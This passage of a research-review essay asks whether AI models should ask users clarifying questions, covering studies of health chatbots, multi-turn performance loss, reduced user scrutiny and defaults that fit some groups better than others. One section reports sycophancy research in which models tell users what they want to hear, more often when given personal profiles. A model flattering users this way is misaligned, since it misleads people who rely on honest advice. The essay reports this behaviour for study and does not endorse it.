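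Simulated users also know what they want. In every method described here, the user has a hidden answer, biography, goal or description, and the assistant's job is to extract it. The assistant therefore can't learn to help a tenant who is still undecided. It also can't learn that some questions are too hard for a user to answer, because the simulated user usually has the answer.

These flaws can have opposite effects. A user who never tires or leaves makes questions seem less of a burden than they are, which encourages an assistant to ask too much. But the reliable corrections that Tang and colleagues saw from simulated users encourage it to guess.

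*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's work with people. The experiments with CollabLLM and the image assistant show that some of what a model learns from simulated users carries over to real ones. But both compared a small model with its untrained version, and both gave people reasons to continue. The writers had to complete eight turns, and the people recreating photographs were paid, were offered a bonus for good results, and could look at the picture whenever they needed an answer.

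## Whether asking improves the answer

Training can make an assistant ask more questions, but whether this improves its answers depends on what counts as an improvement. People may like an answer more, it may fit their circumstances and preferences better, or it may be more correct. An answer can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, a tenant may like a letter that mentions the cold bedroom they told the assistant about. The letter fits their situation if it presses for repairs and they hope to stay in the flat. It is correct only if the law allows the action it threatens, which the tenant can't tell from reading it.

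Users know whether they like an answer, but they are less reliable judges of whether it fits what they meant. In tests of REVOIR, people accepted answers that missed their assigned meaning. To measure correctness, researchers need something to check the answer against, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Few studies of real users have this, so there is more evidence on liking than on fit or correctness, even though liking is the least informative of the three when a mistake would be serious.

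### Whether people like it more

Sayres and colleagues at Google built Wayfinding AI, a health chatbot that asks about a person's situation. They developed it through three interview studies between February and June 2025, in which 33 people tried different versions on their own health questions.

In the first study, ten people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. One version of the chatbot answered at once and then asked questions, while the other asked at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked first. One of them felt more confident because the chatbot "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

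The second study compared Wayfinding AI, which now answered and asked in the same message, with an ordinary Gemini model. The 11 participants had a wider range of questions, including how to manage conditions they already knew about. Six preferred Wayfinding AI and three preferred the ordinary model, mostly because they had less need to narrow their question down. Only one person in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions. The questions appeared at different points in long replies, and people missed them or took them as rhetorical. An assistant that answers and then asks can therefore lose most of the benefit of asking if it presents its questions poorly.

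The third study tested layouts with 12 people. Six preferred the answer in a separate column beside the questions, and four preferred a single column. Everyone wanted to see the answer without clicking a button.

Sayres and colleagues then ran a blinded comparison. In it, 130 people in the United States used the finished Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash in random order, for at least three minutes each. They rated each chatbot separately and then compared the two.

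| Dimension | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI higher | No clear preference |
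| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not rated | No clear preference |

The result for relevance is unsurprising because Gemini's first reply contained no question in 90% of the conversations that people shared. The last row shows no clear preference about which chatbot to use next time, even though people found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored. Perhaps the extra effort offset some of the benefit. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini.

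The two chatbots also had different layouts, with two columns for Wayfinding AI and one for Gemini, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the layout. The ratings don't measure medical accuracy either. People who don't know what is causing their rash can't tell whether a well-tailored explanation is right, and being asked questions may make them less inclined to check.

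In an earlier experiment on everyday writing, people also more often preferred documents written after a chatbot had asked them questions. Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, had 65 people request 71 short documents in total, such as letters and emails. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro asked three questions and then wrote two versions of each document, one based on the request and the answers and the other on the request alone. People saw both versions side by side in random order. They preferred the version that used their answers in 41 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in five.

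In 36 cases people revised one or both versions, and afterwards the preference for the version with their answers was no longer statistically significant. This is partly because there were fewer cases. Among people who had a preference, the share who chose that version fell only from 62% to 58%. But the share who said it was more useful fell from 65% to 52%. This gives some support to the transactional argument that people can fix a quick draft, at least when they can see what is wrong with it. Several people still found revision frustrating and couldn't get the document they had imagined.

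Tix also gave the model different instructions for the two versions, telling it to write a high-quality document with "creative original insights" for the one with answers. This difference may account for some of the preference. People seemed to value the questions in their own right, since 74% agreed that answering had made them think about their request in new ways. Participants in a pilot study had seen little point in questions about details they could add themselves, such as their organisation's name.

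People like an assistant's questions less when it does little besides ask them. In the coaching study by Srinivas and colleagues, 31 people each talked to five chatbots, all using Gemini 1.5 Pro, about a problem such as poor sleep. The facilitative coaches mixed questions with suggestions, the interrogative coaches mostly asked questions, and the directive coach mostly gave advice. The "expert" versions also explored people's motives and offered more encouragement than the basic ones. The table shows how many people ranked each coach first or second.

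| Coach | Overall | For personalised recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert facilitative | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| Basic facilitative | 58.1% | 45.2% |
| Directive | 41.9% | 45.2% |
| Basic interrogative | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Expert interrogative | 3.2% | 9.7% |

The directive coach did better than both interrogative ones, so asking many questions was worse than asking few. The facilitative coaches did well, which suggests that people don't mind questions if they also get something in return. With only 31 people, the order of the middle-ranked coaches is uncertain, but the expert interrogative coach clearly came last.

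The coaching study also gives a reason to distrust language models as judges of what people like, which developers often use them for when training assistants to ask questions. Three professional coaches and a Gemini model rated the same conversations as the participants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the coaches' agreement with the participants ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 across four questionnaires, and the model's from 0.16 to 0.41.

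### Whether it fits better

The right-hand column of the table is a rough measure of fit. The interrogative coaches collected the most information, but participants found their recommendations the least personal. An assistant also has to use what it learns, and participants had to break off many of these conversations before they reached a natural end. This happened in 58% of conversations with the basic interrogative coach and 71% with the expert one, compared with under 20% for the facilitative coaches.

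*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared clarifying questions with writing a better request. It tested eight tasks in summarising, explaining, planning and coding on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Each task began with a short raw prompt, a detailed prompt written with a checklist, or an instruction to ask questions first. Answers were scored out of 8 for task completion, correctness, clarity and compliance with the instructions, so the totals don't separate how well an answer fit the request from whether it was correct. Raw prompts averaged 5.67, clarifying questions 6.67 and checklist prompts 7.50. Checklist prompts needed one turn, and clarifying questions about two.

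The checklist prompts already contained the details that were missing from the raw ones. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a seven-day trip for two people, with a budget of about $2,500, an interest in art, vegetarian food and no driving. Someone who knows these details and thinks to mention them doesn't need to be asked. The comparison shows the value of a complete request, but not how a person who leaves things out would come to write one, which weakens it as an argument for teaching people to write better prompts.

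The evidence is also limited. Each method had only 24 results, which the testers scored themselves, without blinding. Most of the benefit of clarifying questions came from ChatGPT and Claude. Grok scored 5.50 with questions and 5.38 without, and in several trials it asked relevant questions but then strayed from the original task.

The image experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues tests fit more directly, because each participant had a photograph to match. Better questions helped a little on average. Averages like this can hide a larger benefit for people with unusual preferences, since a sensible default already suits people with common ones.

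### Whether it is more correct

The best evidence on correctness comes from medicine, where missing context can do a lot of harm. Bean and co-authors had laypeople act out medical scenarios with language models. According to *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the models included the right condition in their top three 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but only 34.5% of the time when laypeople relayed them.

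Better questions might not eliminate the whole difference. People can also misunderstand a good answer, and clarifying questions about symptoms would not prevent that. Participants who act out a written scenario may also forget a detail they would mention if the pain were their own.

Breda and colleagues tested whether questions help people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app completed conversations with one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot, which the researchers had assigned at random:

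- The base version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does.
- Two versions followed the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. One used a fixed set of questions, and the other could adapt them.
- Two versions chose their own questions. One gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn, and the other gave a list only at the end.

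The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the person reported receiving from a healthcare provider. All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the base version, by an average of 27.6%. The gain is large whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The two versions based on a standard medical history were right 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

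This is stronger evidence for asking than any of the ratings, because it combines random assignment, real symptoms and an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot. One of the versions was a variant of Wayfinding AI, so the result also helps to fill a gap in the earlier studies of that chatbot. The version that gave provisional diagnoses as it went along also beat the base version, so the result doesn't show that the assistant should withhold its answer.

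The measure of correctness has weaknesses. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases. Some people may have misremembered their diagnosis or been misdiagnosed. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only about a third completed a conversation. If long interviews drove away certain kinds of people, the groups may not have been fully comparable by the end. On the other hand, before the clinicians' review, the researchers excluded conversations with too little information for any diagnosis, which may have made the base version look better than it was. Even when one of the five diagnoses was correct, the person may not have recognised it or sought suitable care.

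The finding applies best to facts the user can easily supply, such as the tenant's country, and has little bearing on questions about goals.

### Losing track over several turns

A question has a hidden cost if the model makes worse use of information that arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and co-authors, is the main evidence for this. One of its problems concerns Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour but loses two every 15 minutes to melting, and wants to know when he will have 60. The researchers presented 600 problems and other tasks in three ways:

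1. The model received the complete request in one message.
2. It received the same facts as a list of bullet points, still in one message.
3. A simulated user began with something like "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then revealed at most one further fact per turn.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, giving a model all the facts at once as bullet points worked about 95% as well as the original request. When the facts arrived one at a time, performance fell by an average of 39%. The decline was similar for strong and weak models, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest. In a smaller test of two models, performance fell even when the request was split into only two parts.

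The models lost more consistency than ability. Their results in the best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The researchers found that models proposed full answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. They also gave too little weight to what the user had said in the middle of the conversation.

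Much of this loss comes from answering too soon, which is a transactional habit. The models had no instruction to ask questions or wait, so the 39% loss doesn't measure the effect of a conversation in which the assistant asks, listens and then answers. The experiment also made the task easier by allowing the models several attempts and ending the conversation as soon as one was correct. Laban and co-authors think the loss would probably be greater with real users, who may never supply all the facts.

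All 15 models dated from 2025 or earlier. Tests published in 2026 still show a loss, but its size varies widely. The test closest to the original is *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which spread complete questions across conversations with models that could retrieve documents. Retrieval didn't remove the loss. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

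Two other tests include well-known models but are less relevant to clarifying questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Across models, scores fell by about 2 to 16 points. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, every model, including GPT-5, scored lower on follow-up questions than on the first. But a follow-up is a new request and may simply be harder. The automatic judge in *ToolTurns* also didn't have access to what the agent had found earlier, so it may have marked down good answers.

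Training can also reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) addresses models that can often solve a problem when given all the facts at once but not when given them in pieces. The researchers first trained five small models on sample conversations in which the assistant waited or asked for missing details. This made the models wait too often, so a second stage used each model as its own teacher. The teacher received all the facts in one message, the student received them over several turns, and training brought the student's final answer closer to the teacher's. On school mathematics problems, the models had originally lost at least 31% of their performance in conversation. After training, they reached 92–100% of their original single-turn level. The result suggests that the loss is a habit that training can correct, though the study used models with 3 to 14 billion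 parameters and a simulated user.

### When asking pays despite the loss

When a request is incomplete, the realistic alternative to asking is guessing, so asking should be compared with guessing rather than with the model's performance on complete requests. Laban and co-authors didn't measure how often a guess would have been right. Suppose a model answers 90% of complete requests correctly, and its accuracy falls by 39%, to about 55%, when the facts arrive in pieces. Asking would then improve the answer if guesses were right 40% of the time, but would make it worse if they were right 70% of the time, even before counting the user's effort.

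An assistant can improve these odds by restating the facts before it answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete requests and 59.1 when the facts came in pieces. A final message that repeated all the facts raised the second score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. In the example above, that would raise the model's chance of being right from 55% to about 72%, just enough to beat a guess that is right 70% of the time. The model's earlier wrong attempts were still in the conversation when it received the final message, so Laban and co-authors suggest that users collect all their requirements and start a new conversation. That is close to the list of bullet points, which lowered performance by only about 5%, so the model in the example would be right about 86% of the time.

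Software could clarify a user's request without any work from the user. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models go wrong because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack ability. They added a program that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the loss in performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* also found that consolidating the conversation completely closed the performance gap for some retrieval methods.

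Another approach is to keep the exchange short by having the model ask all its questions in one message. *First Ask Then Answer* (Fu and Du, 2025) does this partly to stop the model drifting from the request, and reports scores about 40% higher than with a plain prompt. The plain prompt lacked the extra information, though, so the comparison doesn't show that one round of questions is better than several. A single round would work badly for problems like the pelvic pain cases, where the order of the questions matters.

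The type of task also matters. When Laban and co-authors had models translate a document two sentences at a time, performance hardly changed, because each new piece left the earlier work intact. Similarly, the assistant can simply add the landlord's name if the tenant supplies it late, but if the tenant reveals late that they want to leave, the whole letter has to change. A model that relies too heavily on its first draft may then produce a confused mixture of the old letter and the new one.

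Some direct evidence suggests that the benefit of asking can exceed the loss. The interviews in *SymptomAI* lasted several turns and still produced more accurate diagnoses. Asking also helped GPT-6-Astra a lot on the telecom support tasks in Zhang and colleagues' work on interruption budgets. In both cases, the assistant needed facts it could hardly have guessed. For the tenant, the assistant would be safest asking about the country and the lease before drafting anything, looking up the law, and then writing the letter from a single restated request that contains all three.

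## What being questioned does to the user's judgement

Even an assistant that asks good questions will sometimes give a faulty answer, and the user is often the only person who can catch the mistake before it does harm. Being questioned first could make the user read the answer more carefully, because the issues are fresh in their mind, or less carefully, because the assistant seems to have understood.

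### An experiment with planted faults

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people recruited online. Half used an assistant that answered at once, and half used one that first asked two clarifying questions. Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds, planning a night in New York or renting a flat in Chicago.

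Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. In one scenario, someone needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they would rather install it themselves or pay someone to do it, and either choice could meet the deadline. The assistant asked about two of the three parts, and its answer followed the person's choices. For the third, its answer followed one of the two options at random.

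The researchers prepared the answers in advance to control the mistakes. Each person saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. A faulty answer might recommend fitting the lock yourself, as the person had chosen, but mention a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. People could catch this without outside knowledge because the requirements were on the screen beside the answer. They could accept the answer unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a follow-up request.

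| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The evidence that the questions made people worse at spotting mistakes is weak. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so people became more willing to accept both, and the gap between the two barely changed. The share of faults they named fell, as did the share they later said they had noticed (from 50% to 40%), but both falls could be due to chance.

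People who answered clarifying questions accepted more answers partly because the questions did their job and the answers suited them better. The other group got answers based on randomly chosen preferences, and asked for something more to their taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that answered questions. This also makes the figures for faulty answers harder to interpret, since a person who rejects a faulty answer because they dislike the hotel hasn't caught the fault.

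The clearest sign of reduced checking is that people who answered questions were more likely to miss a fault in a part the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of the answers when the fault was in one of those parts and 43% when it was elsewhere. They named 23% of the faults in those parts and 37% of the others. The 37% is almost the same as for people who got no questions, which suggests that the questions reduced scrutiny only of the parts they covered. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain this, because requests based on preference differed by only four points.

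Even so, people may have noticed some of these faults and let them stand. In 24% of the cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed a fault, they had left the faulty paragraph unmarked. Those reports are not very reliable, because people gave them just after the researchers had explained the fault.

Both groups saw the same number of faulty answers, although asking is usually meant to reduce them. If the acceptance rates in the table held in general, asking would have to reduce faulty answers by a quarter to stop the number that users accept from rising. The health interviews in *SymptomAI* reduced the share of wrong diagnosis lists by more than a third. But questions about preferences, such as who should fit a lock, don't prevent mistakes such as a missed deadline, so an assistant that asks only about preferences could leave people accepting more mistakes along with more good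 answers. At the same rates, if 10 of every 100 answers were faulty, asking would raise the number of correct answers people accept from about 55 to 68, and the number of faulty ones from about four to five. That would be worthwhile for someone choosing earbuds, but perhaps not for someone who could lose their home over a faulty letter.

Nobody in the experiment had to live with the decision, and people might check more carefully if they did. The faults were also fairly visible. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a source. A mistake about the tenant's right to withhold rent is closer to the factual error. Few tenants would catch it even if the assistant asked nothing, so questions would reduce checking less, but the tenant's own reading offers little protection either way.

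### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues explain the results mainly through grounding. A person who has answered a question and seen the assistant act on the reply may feel the matter is settled and needs no further attention.

People's ratings fit this account. On seven-point scales, those who answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 compared with 5.7) and thought they had fewer requirements to keep track of. Their general trust in the assistant wasn't significantly higher. They seem to have concluded that the assistant was handling this task well, but not that it was more reliable overall.

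The feeling was partly justified, because the assistant did follow their preferences, but they were wrong to assume that it had also met the requirement that went with each one. A tenant could make the same mistake with a letter to their landlord. The letter says they hope to stay in the flat, which shows that the assistant listened, but the threat in the next paragraph may still give the landlord grounds to evict them.

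Another possible explanation is that people skim a paragraph when it contains the option they chose. Zheng and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate this from the effect of the exchange itself. If a good fit alone makes people check less, an assistant that tailors its answers from stored notes would have the same effect without asking anything. Having already thought about the options could also explain why people read the answer faster, but not why they accepted more faults in the parts they had discussed.

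The health chatbot that asked questions also got higher ratings for understanding, and such ratings may rise for the same reason that checking falls.

### Questions that make people reason

A question can direct the user's attention to a weak point in a claim instead of collecting information for the assistant. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. According to *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), people saw a statement alone, with an AI's explanation of its assessment, or with a question that prompted them to assess the argument themselves.

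People who were questioned by an AI about a set of statements were better at recognising the flawed ones than people who got explanations or no help. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, they were also keener to check other sources. One statement claimed that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended in repeal. In the version shown in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, the AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions must fail too.

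The AI in this experiment was always right, so the result doesn't show whether questions protect people from an AI that is wrong. The question about the bill also comes close to giving away the answer. It works only because the AI has already found the flaw. An assistant that wrongly believes the tenant is allowed to withhold rent has no reason to ask that question.

Later tests used AI systems that made mistakes and measured over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's wrong answers. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 203 cases, the AI suggested a wrong answer after the person had answered correctly, and in 94 of those the person switched to a wrong answer. Reflective questions from the AI didn't significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people received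 them, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Accuracy did improve in another group of 18, who could see how confident the AI was.

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 402 people predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. Another group gave their own prediction and their evidence for it, and the AI then questioned the evidence, for example by asking how their confidence would change if they also considered the quality of the kitchen. It then gave its view of that piece of evidence and showed figures from past sales, but never revealed its own prediction.

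People in the questioned group agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 54% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that saw the predictions. But they also disagreed with its correct predictions more often, 28% of the time compared with 20%. Because the AI was right in eight of the ten assisted tasks, each person in the questioned group agreed with about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions on average and about 0.6 fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Some of the drop in over-reliance is unsurprising, because it is harder to defer to a prediction you haven't seen.

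These questions mostly made people more sceptical, whereas Zheng and colleagues' questions made people more accepting. These questions may also have helped people tell good advice from bad a little, since the gap between following correct and wrong predictions was about 18 points with questions and 13 without. But they took more mental effort, and 75 of the 102 people who gave a clear view would have preferred a plain recommendation. Over-reliance fell among people who knew something about the housing market, but not among those who knew little. A method with that pattern would be least helpful to a tenant who has never read a tenancy agreement.

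Any benefit may also end with the conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI corrected people's false beliefs at the time but built no lasting skill in judging new claims. Those dialogues mostly supplied facts and arguments, so people might learn more from being questioned.

### Answers that fit the user's views

The more an assistant learns about a user, the more easily it can tell them what they want to hear, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured it using real conversations instead of invented ones. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges each made an average of 90 everyday requests to a chatbot.

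The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36%. When the models received a short profile of a student and an instruction to personalise the answer, Gemini's rate rose by 45 percentage points and Claude's by 33.

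The students' full conversations raised these two models' rates much less, by 12 and 2 points, so the instruction to personalise may matter more than the information itself. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so length alone can have some effect. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either the profiles or the conversations. It is now a year old, and later models may be even less affected.

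A second test is closer to what happens when an assistant asks about someone's opinions. Two of the models explained possible government policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could work them out, and then by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. These models had to infer the students' politics from requests about coursework and recipes, whereas a direct question would usually reveal them in one turn. Jain and colleagues didn't test direct questions, but they cite earlier findings that models agree more readily when users state their beliefs in the first person.

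An assistant can still learn about the user. If the tenant wants to stay in the flat, the letter should reflect that, but the tenant's certainty that withholding rent is lawful shouldn't change the assistant's account of the law. A sensible precaution is to ask for facts and goals, and to look up the law before asking what the tenant believes about it. This won't always keep beliefs out of the conversation, because people volunteer them, as the tenant did in the first message.

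Sycophancy and reduced checking could also reinforce each other. The tenant has little reason to look for a mistake in an answer that agrees with them and repeats what they said about the flat.

### Helping users keep checking

A simple remedy is to restate the requirements above the answer. The tests of long conversations showed that this helps the model, but it may do little for the reader. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the requirements were already beside each answer, and people still accepted between 39% and 52% of the faulty answers.

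Showing how the answer meets each requirement should work better, because it puts each requirement next to the relevant part of the answer. "Deadline: one week. Bracket arrives: in two weeks" makes the fault hard to miss. A tick beside "installed within one week" would hide it, and an assistant that has overlooked the problem is likely to add the tick. Zheng and colleagues warn that marking a whole topic as covered could strengthen the impression that it needs no more attention. They suggest that the assistant distinguish between the parts it has personalised, the requirements it has checked and the conclusions that depend on assumptions.

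*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers against a document. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy overall. But compared with having only the document, people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanations and less when they saw the passages. For answers that combined information into lists or summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the document alone. Most advice combines information in this way, so although quoted passages are probably the better aid to show beside an answer, they don't replace reading the source.

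The assistant could also prompt the user to think before accepting its work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if one step were different, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't add to mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. People found the "what if" exercise more helpful, so a company that chose between the two on user ratings would pick the one that reduced over-reliance less.

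This result is encouraging for the tenant, whose main problem is an assumption. A prompt such as "What does this letter take for granted about your right to withhold rent?" might make them stop before sending it. But they could notice the assumption and still not know whether it is true. A prompt on every birthday message would also soon become a nuisance. Microsoft warns in its guidance that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with a product's actual users.

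The easiest remedy for users is for the assistant to do more of the checking. Because it can identify which parts of an answer its questions covered, Zheng and colleagues propose that it recheck those parts before replying. They didn't test this or their other suggestions. A second check should catch many faults like those in their study, which can be found just by comparing the answer with a list of the user's stated requirements. But the tenant's list wouldn't include "the letter must be lawful", because the tenant didn't think to say so. The assistant has to add that requirement itself and quote the relevant rule next to the sentence about rent.

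## Whose circumstances a direct answer presupposes

A tenant who can't spot a wrong assumption depends on the assistant guessing correctly, and assistants guess correctly more often for some people than for others. Suppose an assistant writes for an American whenever nobody mentions a country. A tenant in Ohio at least gets a letter written for the right country, while a tenant in Lagos who typed exactly the same words gets one that relies on foreign law. Cases like this suggest an argument for asking that is based on fairness, not on the average quality of answers:

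1. When a request leaves something out, a direct answer fills the gap with a default.
2. The defaults fit some groups of people better than others.
3. Asking would replace the defaults with facts about the person, so answers would fit people more equally.

An assistant can treat users unfairly without anyone intending it. If it always makes the most likely guess, it will tend to be right for people in common circumstances and wrong for everyone else, even if it estimates carefully what is likely.

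### Who the defaults fit

OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. The researchers collected 64 of its answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four centred on another named culture (two Croatian, one Indian and one Vietnamese). Eight said there was no standard wedding, but seven of those still included some detail typical of a Western one. The model could describe other customs, and usually described a Vietnamese wedding when the researchers added the word "Vietnamese" to the question.

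Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, looked for the same pattern across many questions. For each of several traits, such as age or income, they selected up to 1,000 questions that don't mention the trait but whose best answer depends on it. GPT-4o answered them without information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to each kind of user, such as a child, a teenager or a pensioner. By these ratings, the answers better suited people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They also suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts.

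These results depend on Gemini's judgement of what different people need. To check it, Malaviya and colleagues had people rate the answers to 25 questions for each of three traits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The findings on age and culture therefore have moderate support, and the one on income has little. The researchers say a firm conclusion would need closer agreement. The human raters also had to judge on behalf of groups they didn't belong to, so the study doesn't show whether, for example, people on low incomes found the answers less useful.

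A person's country allows a cleaner test, because it is usually easy to tell which country an answer is for. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,936 requests whose right answer depends on an unstated fact about the user, such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a mid-sized Qwen model) answered each request without the fact and then with it. The table shows how often their answers fitted the user, averaged over the four models.

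| What the answer depended on | Fact unknown | Fact stated |
|---|---|---|
| Country or location | 9.8% | 99.7% |
| Religion or culture | 24.7% | 99.7% |
| Field of work or study | 26.2% | 92.6% |
| Preferred style of writing | 39.8% | 93.4% |
| Age group | 66.2% | 87.3% |
| Health condition | 74.0% | 99.2% |

When the models weren't told the user's country, most of their answers assumed the United States or another Western country. The 9.8% depends partly on which countries the researchers chose, and would be higher for an assistant whose users were mostly American. The rise to 99.7% is more informative because it shows that the models could answer suitably for people in other countries once they had the country's name.

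The health row shows that a default doesn't have to favour anyone in particular. Okite and colleagues suggest that models give cautious, generic health advice whoever is asking. Such advice is safe for most people, just as one letter can cover both of the tenant's possible goals.

Evidence from real conversations is less reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 5,657 health conversations from 427 ChatGPT users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers rated each conversation for risk twice, first in isolation and then with a profile of the health facts the user had disclosed in earlier chats. In each country, about a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk with the profile. People who have told a chatbot about their illnesses and medicines are probably more vulnerable than the average user, so the share among all users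 may be lower. Each user in *LUCid* had only one stated condition, while a real person may have several that interact.

The claim that defaults favour some groups is therefore well supported for country and moderately supported for age and culture. Asking which country the user is in won't reveal more basic defaults, such as what counts as a tree or a family.

### Serving the average user

An assistant could know that its defaults fail some people and still do best on average by not asking. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows why with a small mathematical model.

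A user wants something that involves *n* yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to include each of ten activities in a trip. Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes. For instance, one might prefer the cheap activities and the other the expensive ones. Each preference then flips with probability *p*, called the noise, so even a thrifty traveller may want one expensive dinner. The assistant knows how large the clusters are and how much noise there is, but not which cluster this user belongs to. It can ask about *k* of the preferences, and then it guesses the rest:

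Utility = *n* − *k* − number of wrong guesses

Each question lowers the user's utility by as much as one satisfied preference raises it. The assistant always gets a preference right after asking about it, but that gain only offsets the loss from asking. The user's utility is therefore the number of correct guesses about the preferences the assistant didn't ask about, and a question is useful only for what it reveals about them.

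In a case with ten preferences, 10% noise and 90% of users in the majority cluster, an assistant that asks nothing guesses the majority's taste every time. On average, majority users agree with nine of the ten guesses and minority users with one, so the formula gives a mean of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

Now suppose the chatbot asks about one preference and guesses the other nine. If the reply is typical of the majority, it guesses the majority's taste for the rest. A reply typical of the minority is equally likely to come from either group, because 9% of all users are majority users with an unusual preference on that question and another 9% are minority users giving their group's usual answer. If the chatbot then guesses the minority's taste, it identifies the group correctly for 90% of the users in each group and gets 8.1 of the nine guesses right for them on average. It misidentifies the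 other 10% and gets an average of 0.9 right. Both groups therefore average 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38 correct guesses.

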